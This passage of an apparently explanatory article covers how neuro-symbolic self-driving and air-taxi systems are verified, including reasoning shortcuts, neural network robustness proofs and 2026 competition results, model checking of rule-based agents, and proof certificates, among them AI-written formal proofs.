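Training on more tasks helps only if they separate the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that a system trained to add two digits and say which is larger can still learn a shortcut. In their example, training it to add and multiply the same digits leaves no shortcuts. For the car, the warning-tone task was useful because it isolated pedestrians. A task in which pedestrians and red lights had the same effect would have left all 27 mappings in place.

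Changing the rules takes the least effort when it works. An engineer could add a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. An extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. This works only if the data include such scenes and the extractor has learned "green light" correctly, which the stopping rule does nothing to ensure. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes using background knowledge to make some concept combinations more likely during training without forbidding the rest.

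With prototypes, the network compares each new image with the average of a few labelled examples of each concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia developed this version and proved that one labelled example per concept can reduce the count as far as full labelling does. The proof assumes that the network's internal representations of different concepts form separate clusters. This condition is hard to meet on a real street, where pedestrians vary a great deal and many are partly hidden.

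Networks with shortcuts are also usually very confident, a separate problem that uncertainty-aware training addresses. An extractor may give "red light" a probability of 0.99 when the image shows a pedestrian, and no threshold in the planner will catch that. BEARS trains five to ten extractors and rewards them for finding different concept mappings that all produce the right decisions. The extractors agree on concepts that the training determines and disagree on the others. In the driving example, half of them might correctly report a lone pedestrian while the other half report a red light, so each concept averages 0.5. A cautious planner would not let the ambulance proceed with a 0.5 chance of a pedestrian ahead.

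However, the reasoning module should not treat the two averages as independent. Every extractor in this example is certain that the car should stop, but multiplying the averages gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that neither a pedestrian nor a red light is there. The extractors therefore have to pass on probabilities for whole combinations of concepts. NeSyDM, a newer method, does this with a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. It matches or improves on BEARS in tests of calibration and of concept accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. Both methods also show where labels would be most useful, so the first remedy needs fewer of them.

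### Explanations and proofs that use the wrong concept

A self-driving car that relies on a reasoning shortcut may stop correctly for a pedestrian but record "red light" as the reason. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) concludes more generally that a correct answer does not show that the system interpreted its symbols as the user intended.

Proofs stated over concepts have the same weakness. Engineers could prove that the ambulance never proceeds while "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be valid for all 27 mappings, including the 15 that can send the ambulance towards a person.

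Comparing the extractor's outputs with true concept labels can expose the problem, and labelling a test sample takes much less work than labelling a whole training set. Without labels, a team can train several extractors separately and compare their outputs. Disagreement reveals a shortcut, but the extractors may also agree because they all learned the same one. If a labelled test shows that the extractor has only swapped two concepts, engineers can exchange their names and keep the network. If it has merged pedestrians and red lights into one concept, renaming can't separate them, and the team has to retrain the extractor.

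## Proving properties of perception and reasoning together

An extractor that has learned the intended meaning of "pedestrian" may still change its answer when the image changes too little for a person to notice. Attackers can search for such changes deliberately, and sensor noise might produce one by chance. Testers can only try some of the possible changes. Robustness verification instead tries to prove that the output stays acceptable for every image within a stated distance of a given one. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. For an image x, a distance ε and a network that assigns the class f(x), the claim is

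f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, each pixel may independently become lighter or darker by up to one percent of full brightness.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose a tiny network takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and has two neurons. Each neuron computes a sum and outputs zero if that sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
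h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score = h₁ − h₂

The network reports a pedestrian when the score is above 0.45. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. We want to know whether the network still reports a pedestrian if each pixel changes by up to 0.1.

Interval bound propagation passes the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one step at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
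|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Score | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 1.2 − 0 = 1.2 |

The lower bound of 0.4 is under the threshold, so the method finds no proof, even though the network is robust. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ is negative in these ranges, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The interval method's bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no image has both values.

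Methods like this are called relaxations. Their bounds always contain every output the network could produce, so a proof is reliable, but if the proof fails, the property may still hold. An exact solver instead splits each neuron into two cases, depending on whether its sum is negative. Within any combination of cases, the network is a linear formula that the solver can check completely. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out many of these early, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

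The best current tools combine the two approaches. They carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. In this example, those formulas would show that x₁ cancels out. Where the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the problem into parts and bound each part separately, which is called branch and bound. Here, splitting the range of x₁ at 0.6 raises the interval method's lower bound to 0.5 in both parts, which completes the proof.

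### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Its results on five of the benchmarks show what kinds of network are within reach:

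| Network | Property | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | Ten rules about its advice | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| A small version of the object detector YOLO | Still detects the same object | 72 | 66 | 0 |
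| Two small vision transformers | Same class after changes of up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | Same class after small changes to all pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |

These counts measure how well the tools perform, not how robust networks usually are, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy cases. The networks are also simpler than their names suggest. The YOLO detector takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and each vision transformer has fewer than 80,000 weights and classifies only about 60 percent of images correctly.

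The traffic-sign problems are the closest to driving and have the worst results. Two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95 percent of German test signs, yet α,β-CROWN found small changes to the image that altered the classifier's answer in 36 of the 45 problems. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45.

Results were much better on ACAS Xu, partly because it is small and partly because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, which lets engineers write a rule for a whole range of flight situations. Three of the tools settled all 186 problems in less than two minutes each. In another benchmark, the verifiers had to check safety conditions for controllers throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems. There is no comparable way to define a pedestrian in pixels, so image proofs start from one image at a time.

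Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. On small colour photographs, one such network classified 83.5 percent correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 percent stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2 percent correctly, and 35.5 percent were proved to stay correct under changes of that size.

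Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than any competitor. The rules accept a proof unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had already removed most problems with known counterexamples, so wrong proofs could have gone undetected. ACT's result may still be a real advance, but the tool gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the main track, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tool.

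Many verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. A result very close to a decision boundary can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

### Turning a rule into arithmetic

These tools verify networks, but the driving system also has rules. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, attach the rules to the networks and verify the whole. In their example, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between accelerating and braking. The outputs should satisfy two constraints:

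- If there is a red light or a car in front, brake.
- Either accelerate or brake, but never both.

The system calculates the probability that its outputs satisfy both. It uses weighted model counting, the same kind of sum over combinations that gave the probability of "stop" in the first driving example. For a formula φ whose variables v are independent, with probabilities p(v), the count is

WMC(φ) = Σ_ω Π_{v true in ω} p(v) · Π_{v false in ω} (1 − p(v))

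where ω runs over the combinations that satisfy φ. There are 16 combinations of the four variables here, and five satisfy the constraints. Four have the car braking, with or without a red light and with or without a car in front. In the fifth, the car accelerates and the road is clear.

To avoid listing every combination, systems such as DeepProbLog use knowledge compilation. A compiler rewrites the formula once, before the system runs, as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT. Multiplication then replaces AND, addition replaces OR, and 1 − x replaces NOT. The rewriting has to come first because addition is valid only for alternatives that exclude each other. If "red light" has probability 0.6 and "car in front" 0.8, adding them directly would give "red light or car in front" a probability of 1.4. The compiled version of the driving constraints avoids this by saying that the car brakes, or else it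 accelerates and there is no car in front and no red light:

p = (1 − car) · (1 − red) · accelerate + brake

With car = 0.8, red = 0.6, accelerate = 0.3 and brake = 0.7, this gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724. The remaining 0.276 is the probability of accelerating despite a reason to brake.

This formula treats accelerating and braking as a single choice, which matches the action network because the network's two outputs always add up to one. If the circuit treated all four variables as independent, the result would be 0.4972. It would then give a 0.21 chance that the car does both and another 0.21 that it does neither, and both cases violate the second constraint. Manginas and colleagues require the probability to exceed 0.5, so assuming independence would by itself change whether the requirement is met.

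Compilation also has limits. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), one of the more scalable exact compilers can handle the rules of a 6 × 6 Sudoku but not the usual 9 × 9 one. Its circuits also require independent probabilities, an assumption that often fails in practice. Engineers must check the compiler's work too. *XLOG* (2026) describes a system that certifies that each circuit matches the formula it came from. The certificate doesn't cover the earlier steps that turn the program's rules into that formula, so a mistake there would produce a certified circuit for the wrong rule.

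### Bounding the networks and the rule together

The circuit contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which neural network verifiers already support. Manginas and colleagues therefore connect the networks' outputs to the circuit's inputs and save the result in the standard file format for verifiers. The verifier takes a range for every pixel and computes a range for p. An image counts as robust if the whole range for p is above 0.5.

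Suppose that, for some ε, the network outputs can vary within these ranges:

| Output | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Red light | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Accelerate (1 − brake) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The probability of a clear road, (1 − car)(1 − red), then lies between 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Since accelerating and braking add up to one, p is lowest when the clear-road probability and braking are both at their minimum, and highest when both are at their maximum:

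- Exact lower bound: 0.03 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.612
- Exact upper bound: 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.830

Interval bound propagation handles "accelerate" and "brake" as if they could vary separately:

- Interval lower bound: 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.606
- Interval upper bound: 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.860

The lower figure combines a 0.6 chance of braking with a 0.2 chance of accelerating, which add up to 0.8. The upper figure combines 0.8 with 0.4, which add up to 1.2. The action network can't produce either pair. This is the same loss as in the two-neuron example, where the method didn't account for the fact that both neurons depended on x₁. The loss is harmless here because 0.606 is still above 0.5, but a larger circuit gives such losses more chances to accumulate.

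Exact bounds generally take a lot of computation. When each input to the circuit has its own range, the extreme values of p always occur where every input is at one end of its range. The number of such corners doubles with each added input. Unless the formula has been compiled in advance, each corner also requires a weighted model count. The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), proves that a decision version of this computation is NP^PP-complete. Roughly speaking, NP covers searches in which a proposed solution is easy to check, and PP covers questions such as whether more than half of all combinations satisfy a formula. An NP^PP problem is a search in which checking even one candidate may require answering PP questions, and "complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. Compiling the formula in advance removes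 the repeated counting but leaves the search over corners. The relaxation avoids both, but its bounds are wider.

### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues first tested the method on adding handwritten digits. One network reads each digit, with 98 percent accuracy, and a circuit computes the probability of every possible sum. They compared interval bounds for the whole system with a hybrid that uses interval bounds for the network and an exact solver for the circuit. For pixel changes of up to 0.001, the share of test sums that each method verified was:

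| Digits | Intervals throughout | Exact reasoning in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The relaxation loses very little, even with five digits. Most of the decline down the table occurs because a longer sum has more digits that might fail. If about 95 percent of single digits are verifiable, there is about a 78 percent chance that all five are, which is almost exactly the hybrid's figure. The comparison can't show how much the interval method loses inside the network, because both methods use it there.

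The difference in speed was much larger. With five or six digits and changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid verified nothing in 72 hours, although its solver could use up to 1,024 threads. The interval method used one thread and finished every experiment.

### Road scenes

The second test used real dashcam footage. The researchers took one frame every two seconds from 22 videos and kept those whose labels obeyed the braking rule, 3,143 in all. Each colour image has 240 × 320 pixels, or 230,400 separate values. On the test images, the detector was 97.2 percent accurate and the action network 96.3 percent. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image at every distance:

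| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | Images verified as robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness per colour. If the software scales them to run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. On that scale, 96.82 percent of images pass at a distance of about 1/400 of a grey level, 6.21 percent pass at an eighth, and none pass at a quarter. The paper doesn't state its scale, but on the other common ones these distances would be even smaller fractions of a grey level.

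A camera that records only whole grey levels can't produce any of these changes. If its pixels went straight into the network, the original would be the only image covered by the proof that the camera could record. Resizing an image can create values between grey levels, but the changes are still far smaller than visible noise.

The zero in the last row means that the interval bounds were too wide to prove any image robust, not that every image is fragile. A tighter method might do much better. The networks had ordinary training, and Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter bounds and training for verifiability as next steps. They also note that the circuit is tiny here, so the networks account for nearly all the lost precision. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar imbalance in security, where an attacker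 can exploit the network that predicts a system's concepts even though the reasoning on top is a readable circuit.

### Solver-based methods

Earlier researchers used exact solvers to verify combinations of networks and symbolic programs. Akintunde and colleagues (2020) studied groups of agents that perceive through a network and choose actions by conventional control logic. They expressed the question of what such agents can bring about over time as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Xie and colleagues (2022) verified properties that connect the inputs and outputs of several networks, for instance that one network brakes whenever another recognises a stop sign. Daggitt and colleagues (2024) built Vehicle, a language for stating and checking properties of programs that contain networks. Vehicle and the method of Xie and colleagues both use Marabou, a solver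 that combines logic with arithmetic.

These methods can express things that the braking example can't, such as strategies over time, and with enough time an exact solver gives a definite answer. But Manginas and colleagues point out that none of them covers probabilistic reasoning, and that exact solvers scale badly. Marabou took 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone, and it couldn't run on the full system because it lacked some of the necessary operations.

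Solvers are still useful for small networks with complicated properties. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) chose Marabou, through Vehicle, because it accepts a wider range of properties than some faster tools. They turned logical constraints into a training penalty, then checked the trained networks against the same constraints. For robustness on handwritten digits, the share of verified cases rose from 0 to 46 percent on average, though it varied greatly between training runs. On pictures of clothing and footwear, they verified in 97 percent of cases that the network would not confuse the two groups.

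Tools other than Marabou and plain intervals are also now available. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a network that predicts settings for a power grid, followed by arithmetic that calculates how badly those settings violate physical and operating limits. This is similar to attaching a rule to a network, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the benchmark's 69 problems. The competition had no benchmark with a probabilistic reasoning circuit, so it remains unclear how much the stronger tools would improve the road results.

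In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng and colleagues consider end-to-end verification of whole robots and vehicles computationally intractable. They recommend verifying the modules separately and combining the results through contracts like the one for distance. The braking example is consistent with this view because it covers only the step from the pixels of one image to one decision, leaving out the brakes, the road and the next image.

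### Why a stable answer may be wrong

The road experiment tests whether the networks' outputs agree with the rule, which is different from testing whether they are right. Suppose a car has stopped ahead and both networks miss it. The detector gives "car in front" and "red light" a probability of 0.02 each, and the action network gives "accelerate" 0.98. Then

p = 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 = 0.96

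The system is about to drive into a stopped car, but the probability p that its outputs satisfy the constraints is 0.96. If p stays above 0.5 for every nearby image, the verifier will certify the scene as robust. An action network that always braked would also pass on every image, whatever the detector reported, because p can never be lower than the probability of braking. An extractor that had swapped the meanings of two concepts could pass too.

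A stronger property would use labels. If a person has labelled an image as containing a stopped car, the verifier could require "car in front" to stay above 0.5. The digit experiment works this way, since it bounds the probability of the correct sum. But the proof still covers only the neighbourhood of a labelled image. If the stopped car appears slightly further to the left, some pixels along its edges may change by a hundred grey levels or more, far more than these experiments allow. The next image from a moving vehicle is therefore almost certain to fall outside every verified region.

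Some researchers verify robustness to changes that are more meaningful than independent pixel noise. The competition benchmark MetaRoom uses ranges of pixel values that a slightly moving indoor camera would produce. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 problems and refuted six, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds networks from logic gates so that a solver can check robustness globally, without starting from particular test images. Even a globally robust network could be consistently wrong, because robustness only requires it to give consistent answers on similar inputs.

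Verifiers can also calculate how often a property holds instead of checking whether it always does. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* presents an algorithm that cuts the time for these calculations from tens of minutes to tens of seconds on several benchmarks. The result depends on the assumed probabilities of the inputs, and nobody has an exact formula for how often each possible street image occurs. Geng and colleagues do not need one because they take their error bounds from sample runs.

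Another competition benchmark comes closer to proving that a network reads a scene correctly. One network, the generator, produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and four other inputs vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Because the requested distance serves as the right answer, one proof can cover a whole range of distances and surroundings without anyone labelling the pictures. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and refuting it in twelve. The pictures are at most 64 pixels wide, and the proof covers only those the generator can produce, which may exclude scenes such as a pale trailer against a bright sky. If the generator draws a vehicle at the wrong distance, the verifier will also compare the estimate with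 the wrong answer.

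## Verifying the rules and the reasoning engine

To verify the symbolic half of a system, engineers have to show that the reasoning engine draws only conclusions that follow from its rules and the facts it receives. They also have to show that the rules never contradict each other and that they cover every scene. Finally, the rules must be true of the world, which logic alone can't settle. At 30 mph, for example, the engine might derive from its domain model that the car can stop within 18.2 metres. If ice has reduced the available braking from 7 to 2 m/s², the car needs about 50 metres, even though the derivation is still valid.

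Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* that existing methods are partly sufficient when engineers apply them to the neural and symbolic parts separately, and that some hybrid designs need new methods.

### Three sensible rules that conflict

Suppose a car has these rules:

- If a pedestrian is in the lane ahead, stop.
- If an ambulance is behind, keep moving or leave the lane.
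- If a cyclist is alongside, stay in the lane.

Let p, a and c stand for the pedestrian, the ambulance and the cyclist, s for stopping and o for leaving the lane. In logic, the rules are

p → s
a → (¬s ∨ o)
c → ¬o

The car can obey any two of these rules in any scene. To find out whether it can always obey all three, engineers can use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. They need to have it search for a scene in which every possible action breaks a rule. Checking only whether the three formulas can all be true together is not enough, because the solver immediately finds one scene where they are, an empty street.

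There are eight scenes, and the solver can eliminate them in groups by trying one action at a time:

| Action | Obeys all the rules if there is | Scenes eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on in the lane | No pedestrian | 4 |
| Stop in the lane | No ambulance | 2 more |
| Stop and leave the lane | No cyclist | 1 more |

In the remaining scene, a pedestrian is ahead, an ambulance is behind and a cyclist is alongside. The pedestrian rule requires the car to stop. Because the car is stopping, the ambulance rule requires it to leave the lane, but the cyclist rule forbids that. The solver can report the scene and the three conflicting rules. People then have to decide which rule to override, presumably the ambulance rule.

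Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a general form of this check, called realizability analysis, which tests whether the requirements on one component conflict. It matters for rules that apply over time, because an action that is legal now can leave no legal action later. For example, a car might obey every rule as it drives onto a railway crossing, then have to stop for a pedestrian on the far side while another rule forbids stopping on the tracks.

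The solver can also search for gaps, meaning scenes where the rules allow too much. On an empty street, the three rules above permit all four combinations of stopping and leaving the lane, so a car that never moved would obey them. The engineers would need to add a rule about making progress. But the solver can only search scenes that the concepts can describe, so if no concept describes fallen trees, it won't report that the rules don't cover them.

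### Model checking step by step

An agent's rules also change its own state, so engineers have to consider sequences of decisions. Take a much simplified version of the air-taxi copilot that Bhattacharyya and colleagues built in Soar. It gets its position from either GPS or lidar, and has one rule: if the sensor in use is unreliable and the pilot agrees, switch to the other. The requirement is that it never switches to an unreliable sensor. A model checker would proceed as follows:

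1. Describe each state by four facts: which sensor is in use, whether the GPS is reliable, whether the lidar is reliable, and whether the pilot agrees to a switch. This gives 16 possible states.
2. Begin with the GPS in use, both sensors reliable and no agreement from the pilot.
3. Work out every state that could come next. The agent's rule determines the sensor in use, while the other three facts may change in any way.
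4. Do the same from each new state until no more new states appear.
5. Test the requirement on every transition. If one violates it, output the path that led there.

Here the checker finds a violation within a few steps. Both sensors become unreliable, the pilot agrees that the GPS is wrong, and the agent switches to the lidar. Testers could easily miss this, because two sensors seldom fail together. The engineers can add a condition that the agent may switch only if the other sensor is reliable, then run the checker again. If it finds no violation, the requirement holds for every sequence of events in the model, however long.

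Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so the model checker nuXmv uses formulas to represent large sets of states. It can also handle numbers such as altitude and throttle.

### What the air-taxi team checked

The study covered unreliable GPS and an aborted landing, in which a damaged vehicle blocked the pad and the agent proposed other places to land.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues first modelled the pilot and the agent together, with a contract for each. From these contracts they proved nine properties of the pilot-agent team. One is that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. The pilot's contract includes answering every warning about a sensor. The researchers left the case where a busy pilot doesn't answer to later work.

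They then had to show that the Soar program fulfilled the agent's side. Their translator turned the conditions of each Soar rule into a case in nuXmv's description of the next state. For example, one rule proposes the takeoff operation when the agent is in its takeoff state, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. In nuXmv, this becomes a case that sets the next operation to "takeoff" when those conditions hold. Like Soar, the model alternates between selecting a rule and applying it, but it has only two levels of priority among rules.

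The team ran 50 queries, 24 on the sensor problem and 26 on the aborted landing. They checked whether the agent could reach a certain stage of flight, whether a limit always held, such as the throttle never exceeding 1.0, and whether an event always led to the right response. The longest query ran to 140 steps.

The researchers found nine mistakes over the whole process, including the simulations and the work on the team model. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translation, one in the agent's requirements and one in the requirements on the pilot. In one design fault, the rules covered throttle values below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. In another, which also appears in the simplified example, the agent switched to a sensor without checking that it was reliable. The researchers noticed this fault while comparing the agent with the contract.

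A translation mistake can invalidate such proofs. Soar's variables have no declared types, so the translator had to infer them and got some wrong. As a result, nuXmv "proved" properties that should have failed. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately.

The results also depend on a model of the aircraft, which the team derived from a flight simulator. Without it, nuXmv produced unrealistic counterexamples, such as an aircraft at full throttle that stayed at zero altitude. In another counterexample, the sensors went wrong and recovered before the agent diagnosed the fault. That could well happen between tall buildings, so ruling it out in the model may hide a real problem. The team also could not translate the requirements exactly. For example, the contract refers to a recommended sensor, but the Soar agent has no such concept, so the team checked the closest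 equivalent it could express.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verify agents that store beliefs about the world, desires (the goals they pursue) and intentions (the plans they have committed to). Their method checks that the agent makes the right choice given its beliefs. For a car, they might check that the agent never intends to drive on while it believes a pedestrian is ahead. The model checker can vary the incoming beliefs freely and test the agent's choice in each case.

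This needs no flight simulator or other model of the physical world, so it avoids the risk that such a model leaves something out. But it also proves less. The air-taxi team could verify statements about throttle and altitude, provided its model of the aircraft was right, whereas a proof about beliefs cannot establish anything about altitude or whether a person is actually in the road. The proof does clearly separate faults in the agent's reasoning from faults in perception. If a car with a verified agent hits someone, and the log shows that the agent had no belief about a pedestrian, investigators can turn to perception.

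### Certificates for untrusted reasoning

A reasoning engine may be too large to verify, or it may be a language model. Engineers can still use its answers if each one comes with a certificate, a record that a much smaller program can check. The conflict among the three driving rules has a short one:

1. A pedestrian is ahead, so the car stops (pedestrian rule).
2. An ambulance is behind and the car stops, so it leaves the lane (ambulance rule).
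3. A cyclist is alongside, so it does not leave the lane (cyclist rule).
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other.

The checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the rules and the earlier lines, so it doesn't matter how the solver found the argument or whether the solver has bugs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs therefore suits language models particularly well, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model then has to try again.

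The checker itself has to be correct. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, each with a certificate proving that it is safe to run. Keel's developers proved their checker sound, but the proof assumes that the compiled checker behaves as their model of the C language predicts, so they also tested it. They fed about 64 million altered certificates to Keel and to an existing checker called BCF. Keel never crashed or leaked memory. The test exposed five bugs in BCF, two of which the developers found only this way.

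The most impressive examples now come from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude took 11 days to write a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the result as raw data that mathematicians still need to turn into understanding. For a car's reasoning module, it is enough that the conclusion is correct, even if nobody understands the proof.

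A certificate proves exactly the statement that someone wrote in the formal language. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of them. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the checked theorem establishes one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The certificate does not cover the accompanying papers' further statement that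 there are infinitely many.

### Why perception has no such certificate

Suppose an extractor reports that no person is in the lane. A certificate would have to connect that claim to the pixels through checkable steps, which is impossible without a definition of a person in terms of pixels. A program that analyzed the image to confirm the claim would be a second perception system and would need the same assurance. It might be useful as an additional check, but it would not provide what a certificate is meant to provide, a checker that is simpler and more trustworthy than the program it checks.

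Robustness proofs can come with certificates, but a robust answer may still be wrong. In the reasoning component, a planner can propose a route and a small program can confirm that the route keeps a safe distance from every object in the local model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such checks in vehicles usually depend on learned perception to locate the objects.

### The falling cost of proof

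Formal verification of whole programs used to be too expensive for most projects. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the libraries already had test programs that feed them random input. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. The small trusted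 kernel of Rocq, another proof language, checked the results.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

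The seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years, shows that the kernel does what its specification says. This is a stronger result than most of Anthropic's proofs, which show only that a program doesn't crash. A reasoning engine could be proven not to crash and still conclude "go" when the rules require "stop". In one case, Claude was able to go further because a data-compression program had a published standard, and it proved that the Linux kernel's version matches that standard.

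The 2026 case study *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* comes closer to what a reasoning engine would need. An AI agent wrote an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions one by one, for 47 instructions of a simple processor, proved its core correct in Rocq, and converted it to C++, all within 30 minutes. The result passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on random inputs without crashing. A rule engine is also a kind of interpreter, since it applies given rules to given facts, so a similar approach ought to work for a small one.

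Recent work also narrows the gap between a verified program and what the computer runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program as machine code for x86, the processor family in most PCs. Because the proof starts from the machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

### Translating requirements into logic

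Cheaper proofs leave people with the job of deciding what to prove. Suppose the written requirement is "the car must stop when a pedestrian is in the lane". In temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment", one could translate it as

G(pedestrian → stopped)

which no car can satisfy, because it would have to stop the instant someone stepped out. Another translation is

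G(pedestrian → F stopped)

which allows the car to hit the person and stop an hour later. The engineers probably meant that the brakes must respond within, say, 0.2 seconds of detection and stay on until the car has stopped, but the sentence doesn't include any of that.

The second formula is a realistic mistake. The air-taxi team used the same pattern to check that the agent marks the GPS as unreliable after its error exceeds the limit, but as written, that property sets no deadline. The mistake in the agent's requirements was also a translation error. The formula for selecting a sensor had misplaced parentheses.

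Language models can write such formulas quickly, but a checker will accept a valid proof even if the formula is the wrong one. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people had to compare Claude's formal definitions with a technical paper by hand. This was the main human bottleneck and was harder than the proofs. Most of the time went into making the definitions clear enough to read. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude write a formal version of some of the company's software and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't yet show that the software is correct, because the same model also chose what to prove.

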